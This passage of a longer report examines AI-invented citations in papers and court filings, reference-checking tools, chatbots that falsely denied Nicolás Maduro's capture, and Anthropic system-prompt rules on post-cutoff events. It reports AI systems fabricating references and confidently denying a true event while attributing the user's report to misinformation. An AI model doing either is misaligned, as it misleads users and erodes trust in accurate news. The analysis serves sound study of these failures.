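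Both audits used PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers, but their totals are very different. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Much of the gap is probably because the *Lancet* audit skipped references without a PubMed identifier. Invented references are especially likely to lack one, since the works were never in PubMed. Zhao's estimate could also be too high if authors have begun to cite more real works that the databases do not cover. Neither audit can show that AI produced a particular reference, but AI is the most likely main cause of the increase, given its timing and size.

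In a third audit, the news team at *Nature* and the company Grounded AI used a program to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists then checked the top 100 publications by hand. They followed each reference's link or DOI, searched the web and then looked in the journal's archive.

| Result of the manual check | Publications |
|---|---|
| At least one reference to a work that does not seem to exist | 65 |
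| The suspicious references were genuine | 22 |
| Unclear | 13 |

Even among the most suspicious papers, more than a fifth were false alarms, some because the program did not recognise a journal's reference format. The unclear group included papers that cited regional journals in languages other than English, where coverage is likely to be worst. Naddaf and Quill count the unclear papers separately, not as fakes. From the 65 confirmed papers, they estimate that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. The estimate may be too low, because hundreds of lower-ranked papers also carried some risk and nobody checked them.

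### Genuine references called fake

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free programs on 104 references they had already checked by hand. Of these, 71 were genuine and 33 had problems, ranging from a wrong DOI to a work nobody could trace.

| Program | Faulty references caught, out of 33 | Genuine references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
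| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the genuine ones. Many of these flags indicate only a partial match or mismatched details, not that the reference doesn't exist, but a busy editor might not notice the difference. The test used only three documents, so the ranking of the programs may not hold elsewhere. But the errors probably have general causes, including mistakes in reading references from PDF files and gaps in the databases.

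Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker. It flagged seven as especially suspicious, but when he traced each one, all seven turned out to be real. Some had no DOI, some appeared under the title of a different version, and others had a wrong author or year. In one title, "Cite Unseen" had become "Unseen".

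The GPT-5.2 result comes from an evaluation of CiteAudit, another reference checker. On references prepared for the test, GPT-5.2 caught about 91 percent of the fakes and accepted all 3,586 genuine references. On references from published papers, it caught about 78 percent of 467 fakes but rejected 1,380 of 2,889 genuine ones, so almost four in five of the references it labelled fake in that set were real.

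In ordinary use, genuine references would make up a much larger share of those rejected, because fakes are much rarer. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, 10,000 references would include about 39 invented ones. GPT-5.2 would catch about 30 of them and reject nearly 4,800 genuine references. Its perfect score on the prepared set did not predict these errors, perhaps because references in published papers are messier and cite more obscure works.

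In the *Nature* audit and in Tay's test, the false alarms were resolved when a person looked up the reference. None of these accounts describes an author who lost a paper because a genuine citation was judged fake. An author could usually defend such a citation easily by producing the work, so a false denial of a published article is easier to correct than most. That helps much less when a student asks a chatbot about an article, is told it doesn't exist and stops looking.

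### Penalties

How a conference, journal or court decides that a reference is invented matters more as penalties become heavier. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 papers with invented references at several language-technology conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and reported 100 invented references in 53 of them. GPTZero's staff checked each flagged reference by hand to rule out archive material and works that databases had not yet indexed.

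The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted because the papers cited works that did not exist. Some authors had already made travel plans. The organisers used an automatic checker to flag possible problems, and senior organisers reviewed every flag. ACL later decided that the affected papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process. According to GPTZero, EMNLP, another large conference in the field, may reject a paper for a single reference that its organisers can't verify and may bar all of the paper's authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027.

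The rules differ in how much evidence they require. arXiv can ban authors for a year, but only if there is "incontrovertible evidence", in the words Tay quotes, that they failed to check what an AI wrote. EMNLP's rule applies to any "unverifiable" reference, which could include a real thesis in a provincial library. Reviewers should catch most such cases if they ask the author for a copy before deciding. The machine-learning conference ICLR makes authors responsible for whatever an AI writes for them. It treats invented references as a sign of careless AI use, and Naddaf and Quill report that it rejected every 2026 submission in which it confirmed such a reference.

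Journals respond differently to citations that cannot be found. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and that their authors may not resubmit the work. Other journals allow corrections when the error does not affect the conclusions. *Broken citation or academic misconduct?* (Compton, 2026) advises editors to check before they assume misconduct, since reference managers, publishers' records and broken links can also corrupt a citation.

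Courts have been harsher. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi removed four lawyers from a case over invented citations and barred two of them from appearing in that district for two years. The same month, a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers whose briefs contained nonexistent cases and made-up quotations, which the lawyers later tried to explain as typing errors. The law firm Steptoe quotes the appeals court's view that lawyers must do more than confirm that a citation is real and roughly on the right subject.

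Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so the database leaves out most genuine citations that an opponent merely called fake.

### How copying makes an invented reference look real

People often copy references from other papers without reading the cited works. Once a few papers have copied an invented reference, Google Scholar may create an entry for it. These entries are labelled "[CITATION]", which means that Google Scholar found references to the work but not the work itself. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay discusses one such entry with 43 citations. Its two supposed authors have written on similar topics, but no publication matches the reference. Tay also notes that references like this existed before language models,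 much as dictionaries had ghost words such as *dord*.

If most of the 43 citations were copied from one another, they provide hardly more evidence that the paper exists than the first one did, even though they make it look as if 43 people have seen it. A search for the title now returns a result, so f, the chance in the coverage formula that an invented thing seems familiar, has gone up for this search.

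Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have increased steeply since 2024. Their method counts a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited a work with the same title. This rule is sensible for old books that no index includes, but it would also accept an invented reference that enough people have copied, which is one reason their estimate may be too low.

Peer review does not reliably stop the copying. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions, and found that 85 percent of the references they judged to be invented were still there. Columbia Nursing reports that other papers have cited some of the works in the *Lancet* audit, and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments.

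An invented case can gain authority even faster in court. ABA Journal describes a California dispute between former partners over a pet dog, in which one side's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer did not notice and repeated them in a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. Anyone who searched for the cases could have found them in a judge's order and might reasonably have assumed that someone had read them.

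Copying also threatens the most effective safeguard against invented references. Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind retrieve records from an index before the model writes anything. In the design that Tay describes, each record gets a label, the model cites the labels, and an ordinary program checks that every label in the answer belongs to a retrieved record. This check catches any paper the model invents, but if an invented reference is already in the index, the tool can retrieve it and cite it like any other paper.

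## Chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and the rules written since

On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Major news organisations reported it within hours. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time that day, the magazine *WIRED* asked four AI services why it had happened, and two of them denied that it had.

Unlike a missing book or a rare word, which can leave some trace in a model's training text, an event after the training cutoff leaves none, so a model that relies on memory cannot recognise it, however important it is. Such events are often the easiest to check, and a web search would have confirmed Maduro's capture in seconds.

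### The test

*WIRED* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. The question presupposes that both things had happened. *WIRED* used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, since those are what most people use. Perplexity is an AI search service that advertises real-time answers to any question.

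ChatGPT wrongly rejected the presupposition, replying "That didn't happen" and adding that Maduro was still in power. It then described recent tensions between the two countries. Although the user had made no mistake, ChatGPT suggested possible causes for one, such as sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or confusing sanctions and criminal charges with military action.

Perplexity replied that no credible reporting or official record supported the premise that Maduro had been captured, and that he remained president "as of late 2025". It said that any sensational claims the user was seeing probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

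The other two services did better. Claude first answered from memory, then searched the web and corrected its answer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom *WIRED* consulted, writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that neither Claude nor Google mishandled the question.

### Coverage of zero

The version of ChatGPT that *WIRED* used had a training cutoff of September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a CJR article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University.

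ChatGPT's reply resembles Victoria's reasoning about the rumour of war with Canada. Someone who had followed the news all morning and seen no report of a raid on Caracas could have reasoned as she did, but without a search ChatGPT had no news from the previous fifteen months.

In the coverage formula, c is therefore zero. For events after the cutoff, f is close to zero as well, because an invented event is just as unfamiliar as a real one. The formula reduces to

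P(happened | not recognised) = e / [e + (1 − e)] = e

so the model's failure to recognise the event should have left its estimate exactly where it was.

That estimate might still have been low, because the United States rarely captures another country's president. But the question was evidence that a raid had happened. Suppose the chance of such a raid since the cutoff was 1 in 200, and that people are 1,000 times more likely to ask why it happened if it did than if it didn't. The chance of a raid, given the question, is then about 83 percent. If hoaxes and thrillers prompt so many similar questions that the factor is only 100, the chance is still about 33 percent, which is far too high for a flat denial.

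ChatGPT did have one relevant fact from its training, that Maduro was president. A president in office in September 2024 will usually still be in office fifteen months later, so without other information it is fair to guess that he is. But that fact is a poor reason to reject a report that he has just lost office, because the model would have it whether the report was true or false.

The names in *WIRED*'s question may have made things worse, because they were familiar and only the event was new. Andrej Karpathy's name seemed to switch off the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If ChatGPT has a similar mechanism, the names alone could have pushed it towards answering.

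If news sites would report the capture of a president within hours 999 times out of 1,000, a search that found no such report would cut the 83 percent to about half a percent. After such a search, ChatGPT would have had good reason to say, as it did, "That didn't happen". Perplexity's reply appealed to credible reporting, which suggested it had made this kind of check. But as Marcus points out, accurate reports already existed when *WIRED* asked, and Perplexity missed them.

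### An old model or a missed search

*WIRED* called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, and reminded readers that chatbots are likely to be out of date. Marcus had told the magazine much the same about language models used without other tools.

The Tow Center disagreed, concluding that the real problem was inconsistency in deciding when to search. When it put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the training data was presumably as old as before.

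Searching takes computing power and makes the user wait, so chatbots do not search for every question. An automated system uses the prompt and its context to determine whether to search. The companies do not disclose how these systems work, and CJR suggests that a system may wrongly classify a question as answerable from training data alone. That would be an easy mistake with *WIRED*'s question, because training data that clearly describes Maduro as president appears to provide a complete answer, and nothing in it indicates that it is out of date.

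Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, gave *WIRED* a different explanation. He said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent fewer resources on it, which could have led to an answer from old data. If the system flagged the question because the event sounded unlikely, it would also spend fewer resources on other surprising news, which most needs checking.

The Tow Center's comparison does not rule out that OpenAI fixed the problem between the two tests. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from *WIRED* and thought the company had already patched it. But Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported in an article updated on January 5 that ChatGPT was treating the capture as speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. As late as April, the blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026) described a long dispute in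 which ChatGPT rejected the claim that Maduro had fallen. These are single conversations, perhaps with different versions and settings, so they provide little evidence of how often the error occurred, but they fit the Tow Center's account better than they fit a lasting repair.

Chatbots can answer questions about the day's news accurately when they search for it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 150 new multiple-choice questions a day based on that day's reports from six BBC regional services, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. The questions asked for details such as exact figures and named sources. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6 percent correct, and Grok 4 reached 95.0 percent, although results varied considerably within the averages. These questions took the event for granted and included the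 right answer among the options. They tested whether a chatbot could find a detail, which is easier than deciding whether to believe a startling report.

The two diagnoses are compatible. The model lacked the information because of its training cutoff, and it did not get it because it did not search. Neither explains why ChatGPT denied the event. Even without searching, it could have replied that it knew of no such raid but that its information ended in 2024.

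The Tow Center calls the missed search a "product defect", because the companies advertise current information and the question was a straightforward one about current events. That seems fair. *WIRED*'s reminder is useful advice, but users cannot see how the system has classified a question, and the same chatbot may answer from current news one day and old training data the next.

### When the user is right

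A false denial can end a user's search and also give them a reason to distrust accurate news, as the replies about Maduro did. A user who later saw the raid on a newspaper's front page could dismiss it as a sensational headline, because ChatGPT had already offered that explanation. The Tow Center warns that such answers may persuade people that someone has manipulated them.

CJR is too generous in describing Perplexity's answer as technically accurate because it dated its information to late 2025. That date applies only to the claim that Maduro remained president. The claim that there had been no such invasion was undated and false.

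Fake images and videos about the raid added to the confusion. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, examined an AI-generated image of soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro. In authentic images, the agents escorting him were not in fatigues. PolitiFact also found clips of supposed celebrations in which flags were inaccurate and objects vanished. A user who spotted one of these fakes and then read that the raid never happened would have had two apparent reasons to disbelieve a true report. A good reply to a question about the image would confirm that the capture happened and explain that the image does not show it.

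If the raid had been a hoax, ChatGPT's reply would have been correct, and its remarks about misleading headlines might have helped. The model had no information that could distinguish a hoax from a real raid.

### Facts that Anthropic wrote into Claude's prompt

A developer can fill some of the gap after the cutoff with a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic explains in *System Prompts* that it uses one in Claude's website and apps to provide up-to-date information, such as the current date. A model's parameters don't change as the months pass, so without a date the model cannot work out how much news it has missed.

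Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the prompts for its chat services. Several instructions in those prompts concern denials. Anthropic may have written them for reasons unrelated to the Maduro test, in which Claude did comparatively well.

The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, stated that Donald Trump was the current president and gave the date of his inauguration in January 2025. Willison explains that without this line the model would deny that Trump was president, because its training data ended too early and it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election.

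So this model not only lacked the news but had also learned that a very similar claim was false, and it apparently treated the new, true claim as another instance of the old one. ChatGPT may have made a similar mistake when it dismissed the raid as rumour, since its training text probably contained many exaggerated stories about Venezuela. More training on corrections of false claims would not obviously help, and it might make some true reports look more suspicious.

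Anthropic removed the line about Trump from the next prompt, for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extended to January 2026. This was sensible, because a statement about who holds an office becomes false when someone else takes office. If the prompt had still been in use after Trump's presidency, the line would have caused the kind of error it was meant to prevent.

A later notice concerns an event at Anthropic itself. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. Claude Opus 5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so it could not know this from training. A story about a company withdrawing its newest products within days might well look like a hoax to a model without this information.

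The notice gives the dates, links to Anthropic's statement and states that it is Claude's only source on the events. It instructs Claude to confirm them if asked and not to deny that the suspension happened. Anthropic had already included the notice in the prompt of July 24, and Willison (2026) says it is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls.

This notice is better designed than the line about Trump because it adds that things may have changed since, and it tells Claude to search for newer information when it can. If the fact goes out of date, the notice still won't be a false claim about the present.

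Facts in a system prompt also carry more authority than the same facts in a user's message. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in the user's turn that may be falsely attributed to Anthropic. Some caution is necessary because people do try to mislead chatbots. But a model that extends it to ordinary statements about the news will discount a true report because it came from a user, as ChatGPT and Perplexity did.

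### "I don't have access to that"

Another instruction, which Anthropic added with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, covers Claude's claims about its own abilities. Some of Claude's tools, such as a calendar or a search of past conversations, may not be loaded when a conversation starts, so Claude must search the available tools before concluding that it lacks an ability. As Willison quotes the rule, "I don't have access to X" is correct only after that search has confirmed that no matching tool exists.

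A statement such as "I don't have access to your calendar" is a claim about the software around the model, though it sounds like an abstention because the model is talking about itself. If the calendar tool is available, the statement is false, and the user may give up on something that would have worked.

The list of tools is nearly complete. The company that runs the chatbot decides which tools to connect, so a tool missing from the list is almost certainly unavailable in that conversation. The rule requires Claude to check the list before it denies anything, much as a coding assistant should check a registry before rejecting a package or a version that is newer than its training data. A search can still miss a tool if it uses the wrong name.

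### Neither confirming nor denying

A developer cannot write a notice for every event after the cutoff. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, contains a more general rule. The prompt puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026. It tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events if it cannot verify them without a search, and to admit when it cannot know whether an event happened.

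According to the prompt, Claude should also answer as a highly informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from the present date. The comparison is apt because a well-informed person who had skipped six months would be surprised to hear that a president had been captured, but would hardly insist that it had not happened.

When asked who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. If ChatGPT had followed such a rule in January, it might have truthfully replied that Maduro was president as of September 2024, that it had no later information, and that it could not confirm or rule out a raid. Adding a date is not enough if the reply also treats the user's report as misinformation, as Perplexity's did.

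In the steering experiments on Gemma 2, strengthening the signal for unknown names made the model refuse more often but hardly changed whether it abstained or denied. An instruction to abstain rather than deny addresses that choice directly.

Fable 5.1's prompt includes further instructions against fabrication. If Claude gives a web address, identifier, figure or name that it cannot verify, it has to say so, and if it has no real basis for an answer, it should say that it does not know. Together with the rule on later events, these instructions discourage Claude from inventing details of an unfamiliar event and from declaring that the event did not happen.

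When Anthropic revised the prompt for Opus 5 on November 9, 2026, it kept the rule on confirming and denying but changed the date to May to match that model's earlier cutoff. Fable 5.1's prompt has no notice about the suspension of Fable 5. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June, late enough to include the suspension but not the restoration of access on July 1.

OpenAI has taken a more general approach in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, ranks the outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. ChatGPT's reply, "That didn't happen", was confident and wrong, so it falls in the worst category.

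That ranking applies to every kind of question, whereas Anthropic's rule covers one situation and specifies what to do in it. But the ranking treats a false denial and a fabrication alike, since both are wrong answers. It also gives only an order, and to choose between denying and abstaining, a model would need to know how likely the denial is to be right and how much worse a wrong denial is than no answer.

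### Gaps that a rule does not reach

Individual notices work only for gaps that someone has identified. Anthropic could foresee questions about the president and its own products, but not about every election, death or product launch after the cutoff. The notices also need constant revision. Breunig (2026) compares successive prompts in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* and finds that the prompts have to accommodate models' quirks and product designs that keep changing.

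Adding more instructions may not help much either. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, says that more instructions and examples no longer automatically produce better results with the latest models, and that the company now prefers to guide them with context instead of hard prohibitions. The suspension notice is mostly such context, since it tells Claude what happened and when.

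The general rule covers many more cases, but it depends on dates, which users often leave out. Nothing in *WIRED*'s question indicated when the raid took place. Before applying the rule, the model has to consider whether the thing could have happened after its cutoff. This is clear enough for a new law or film, but less obvious for the Ostrander Clock Museum, which might have opened in 1961 or last month.

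If the museum opened in 1961, the rule offers no protection, because the missing information falls within the period that the training data covers. The cutoff marks one large gap at a known date, but there are many smaller gaps, on subjects such as minor researchers, regional journals or family sayings. These have no date attached, so an instruction about events after June does not cover them.

Li and Shi's results on news events suggest that coverage of an event builds up for years, so the cutoff is also not a sharp boundary. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic gives June 2026 as both the reliable cutoff and the end of Fable 5.1's training data, which left events from that June very little time to accumulate coverage. A model that abstained about July but confidently denied unfamiliar events from late June would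 follow the rule as written and still make the mistake it is meant to prevent.

For questions a search can settle, the instruction on when to search matters more. Fable 5.1's published prompt often recommends a search but does not explain when Claude should start one itself. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about another missing instruction, its reply described additional prompt blocks for individual features, including guidelines for web search, which Anthropic does not publish. A model's description of its own prompt could be wrong, but this one would explain the omission. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, lists search triggering among the behaviours that may need attention. The Tow Center blamed ChatGPT's denial on its decision about when to search, and developers still have to adjust that decision from one model to the next.

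Even when a chatbot searches promptly, what it can conclude from finding nothing depends on the event. News sites everywhere would report the capture of a president within hours, so finding no report by then would be strong evidence of a hoax. But a small town council's vote might appear in one local newspaper a week later, or only in the council's minutes. Right after any event, there may be nothing reliable to find. A chatbot can then report that it found no confirmation and give the time of its search.

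Refusing to deny anything can also leave users without an answer they want. Suppose a user with web search switched off asks whether a famous singer died this morning, as a social media post claims. Under the rule, Claude would have to leave the question open, which is reasonable because it has no information about this morning. It would be less reasonable to remain neutral about a report that somebody found the largest prime number last August. Mathematicians have known since antiquity that there is no largest prime, so a model can reject the report without a search. The rule allows this because it applies only to claims that Claude cannot verify from what it knows.

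These instructions also affect only some of the models' users. Anthropic states that they do not apply to its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A travel app or customer-service assistant built on the same model has such a rule only if its developer adds one.

A published prompt shows what a company wants its model to do, but not how often the model does it. To measure that, researchers could collect real events from after the model's training cutoff, invent others that sound equally plausible, and ask the model about both. With search switched off, the model should abstain at about the same rate on the real and invented events, because it has no information to tell them apart. Any flat denial would be unjustified, even if it happened to be right. With search switched on, the model should confirm the real events and, where news coverage is dense enough,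 deny the invented ones.

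## What the cases share, and how to weigh the two errors

The table shows how the cases differ in what a model can recall and what a lookup can settle. The first row covers the tests on Gemma 2, Claude 3.5 Haiku and PhantomBench, which used many kinds of names.

| Kind of thing | Complete list? | How fast it changes | Coverage in training data | Can a lookup settle it? | Error that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
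| People, terms and other names | No | Constantly | Good for famous ones, poor for most | It can confirm, but rarely rule out | Both |
| Emoji | Yes | About once a year | Good, but mixed with false memories | Yes | Fabrication (a seahorse emoji) |
| Software packages | Yes, one per registry | Within minutes | Good for popular packages | Yes, at the time of the check | Fabrication |
| Words and idioms | No | Constantly | Good for common words | It can confirm, but rarely rule out | Both |
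| Published works | Only for single journals | Daily | Uneven | Usually, if several indexes agree | Both |
| Archive records | No | Slowly | Almost none | Rarely, without an archivist | Fabrication |
| Events after the cutoff | No | Hourly | None | Yes for major events | False denial (Maduro's capture) |

The models made errors even when a complete list existed, because they answered from memory. The clearest false denials concerned things that the training text probably covered poorly or not at all, such as rare Spanish words and Maduro's capture.

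In most of the cases, the model's reply seems to have depended largely on how familiar the name or its parts were. Familiarity is a good guide to whether something exists only where the training data covers nearly everything of that kind.

Lookups have gaps too. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured how much this matters when models check references. Working from memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged about 13 percent of genuine references as faulty. With up to five lookups per reference, it caught nearly all the faulty ones but also flagged 43 percent of the genuine ones. Models with this kind of access tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many papers that the others have. (A flag could also mean a wrong detail, such as the wrong conference, so not every false flag was a false denial.)

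Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when no source lists it or when its details contradict the record. They built a two-stage checker that passes only the uncertain references to Sonnet. It still caught 99 percent of the faulty references and flagged under 4 percent of the genuine ones. They developed the first stage alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on its performance.

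### The case for abstaining

A model that says "I don't know of that museum" only has to be right about its own memory, and the statement can be true whether or not the museum exists. "There is no such museum" is true only if the museum does not exist, so to say it with good reason, the model also needs to estimate what share of existing museums it knows about.

A false denial is also hard to discover, because someone who believes it will probably stop looking. If the model abstains instead, they can keep searching or mention something the model could not know about, such as a ticket from last summer's visit.

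Telling a model to point out false assumptions can make it challenge more of them, but it can also make the model challenge many sound questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false assumption when the prompt only asked for an answer. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions instead of answering, it challenged 74 percent of them, but also 57 percent of the sound questions. In one case it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance, challenging 76 percent of the false assumptions and 78 percent of the sound questions.

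The instruction made both models object more often but no better at distinguishing right objections from wrong ones. About a quarter of the questions in the full collection rest on a false assumption. In 1,000 questions with that mix, Llama would correctly challenge about 185 and wrongly challenge about 430, so seven in ten of its objections would be mistaken. Anyone who must choose one policy for a model like this has good reason to prefer abstention.

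### The case against always abstaining

"I don't know when the Ostrander Clock Museum opened" is an abstention, but it implies that the museum did open. Even "I don't know of that museum" leaves the asker's beliefs unchanged. If another chatbot invented the museum, the asker may still plan a visit. A programmer who hears only that a model does not know a package may install it later, after an attacker has registered the name.

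Abstaining can also waste a lot of time. If a model has good grounds to say that an article doesn't exist but abstains, a student may spend an afternoon looking for it.

An abstention can also be false. A model that can recall every US president misreports its own knowledge if it says it does not know whether one was called Batkin. If it always abstains, it will give the same reply about a minor-league player called Batkin. The asker then cannot tell that the president almost certainly does not exist, while the player may just be someone the model has never come across.

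Some models can also challenge false premises while rarely objecting to sound requests. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, identical except that one request in each pair contained a false premise. The models detected 49 percent of the false premises and wrongly objected to only 24 of 4,400 sound requests, or 0.55 percent. If a quarter of all requests had a false premise, only about 3 percent of objections would be mistaken, compared with Llama's 70 percent. However, the models had context to check each request against, which a question about an unfamiliar museum does not provide.

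The arguments for abstention and for denial each fail in some cases. Abstaining is hard to defend when the question is about President Batkin, and so is denying that a small museum exists because its name is unfamiliar. The harder cases involve things that are well documented but have no complete list, such as a novel supposedly by a well-known writer. In those cases, the better reply depends on how likely the thing is to exist and how much harm each error would do.

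### Working out the decision

Suppose that an abstention costs 1 whether or not the thing exists, a correct denial costs 0 and a false denial costs 10. If q is the chance that the thing exists, the expected costs are

cost of denying = 10q

cost of abstaining = 1

so denying is better only if q is below 0.10.

The first section's two examples fall on either side of this threshold. With coverage of 0.99, an unrecognised thing had a 0.087 chance of existing, so a denial has an expected loss of 0.87 and is slightly better than abstaining. With coverage of 0.30, the chance was 0.87, so the expected loss is 8.7 and the model should abstain. If the loss from a false denial is 30 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 1/30, or about 0.033, and the model should abstain in both cases.

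A search can change this. Suppose it finds 90 percent of the things that exist, whether or not the model recognises them, and never returns a false match. In the first example, out of 1,000 questions, the model failed to recognise 9 real things and 95 invented ones. The search would miss an average of 0.9 of those real things, so the chance that a thing it doesn't find is real would be 0.9/95.9, or 0.009. In the second example, it would miss 63 of the 630 unrecognised real things, and the chance would be 63/158, or 0.40. After the search, the model could deny that the thing exists in the first example even if a false denial has a weight of 30, but it should still abstain in the second even if the weight is only 10.

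The result is different if the search misses the same things that memory misses.

| Chance that the thing exists | Coverage 0.99 | Coverage 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not recognise it | 0.087 | 0.87 |
| A search also finds nothing, and misses things independently | 0.009 | 0.40 |
| A search also finds nothing, and its misses overlap with memory's as much as possible | 0.087 | 0.49 |

The search finds 90 percent of the 900 real things and misses the other 90. In the first example, those 90 could include all 9 that the model does not recognise, which are the only ones it needs help with. The search would then add no information. To justify a denial when a false one carries a penalty of 30, the search would have to find about 64 percent of the real things that the model does not recognise. Its success rate on well-known museums does not show whether it can do that.

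Measured error rates for references can be compared with these thresholds. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an automatic check of references written by language models. When another model searched the web for 75 references that the check had classed as hallucinated, 8 turned out to be real. That rate, 0.107, is almost exactly the threshold for a false denial weighted at 10, and the sample is too small to show whether the true rate is above or below it. Invented references are much rarer in conference submissions. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2 percent of references were faulty, only about one in six flags would be correct even from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best precision of the models they tested. Such a flag is a reason to check a reference, but it is far too weak to support a denial.

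The assumption that an abstention always costs 1 favours abstaining, because it leaves out the harm of letting a false belief stand. If an abstention costs 3 when the thing does not exist and 1 when it does, denying is better when

10q < q + 3(1 − q)

which means when q is below 0.25. Someone who cares a lot about uncorrected beliefs should therefore deny more readily, but even they should not deny at 0.40.

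These weights are assumed rather than measured, and the right values change from one question to the next. A reader wrongly told that a novel does not exist may lose an evening's reading, but a patient wrongly told that a rare disease does not exist may stop seeking treatment for it. A chatbot often cannot determine how much is at stake, which is a reason to weigh false denials heavily when the question might concern someone's health, money or legal position.

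### What fabrication costs

When the thing does not exist, a fabrication does more harm than an abstention because it confirms the mistaken belief and adds details that make it more convincing. When the thing does exist, the fabricated details are probably wrong, but the asker still correctly believes that it exists. Suppose a fabrication does 10 units of harm in the first situation and 4 in the second. Its expected harm is then at least 4, however likely the thing is to exist, so abstaining is always better if it does less than 4 units of harm.

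| Chance that the thing exists | Abstain | Deny | Fabricate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 1 | 0.87 | 9.5 |
| 0.87 | 1 | 8.7 | 4.8 |

When the errors are weighted this way, denying something that probably exists is worse than inventing details about it, but inventing details is worse if the thing probably does not exist. Neither error is always worse, and a model seldom has to choose between them because it can abstain.

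In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and each invented a different expansion. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. Answering "PGGB doesn't stand for anything" would also have been wrong, because it is a false denial. A model that did not recognise the letters should have abstained or asked for context.

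Fabrications are probably easier to study than false denials. Researchers were able to audit millions of papers because an invented reference can be checked, but no audit can count the real sources that people gave up looking for after a model said they didn't exist.

### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Developers choose and improve models partly by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why fabrication persists. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

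Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave "I don't know" no credit. The tenth gave it partial credit but might still have scored it below an answer containing invented details. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four well-known benchmarks also give it no credit, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which even a random guess scores higher on average than abstaining.

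On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost everything, though more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but it ranks second on accuracy alone.

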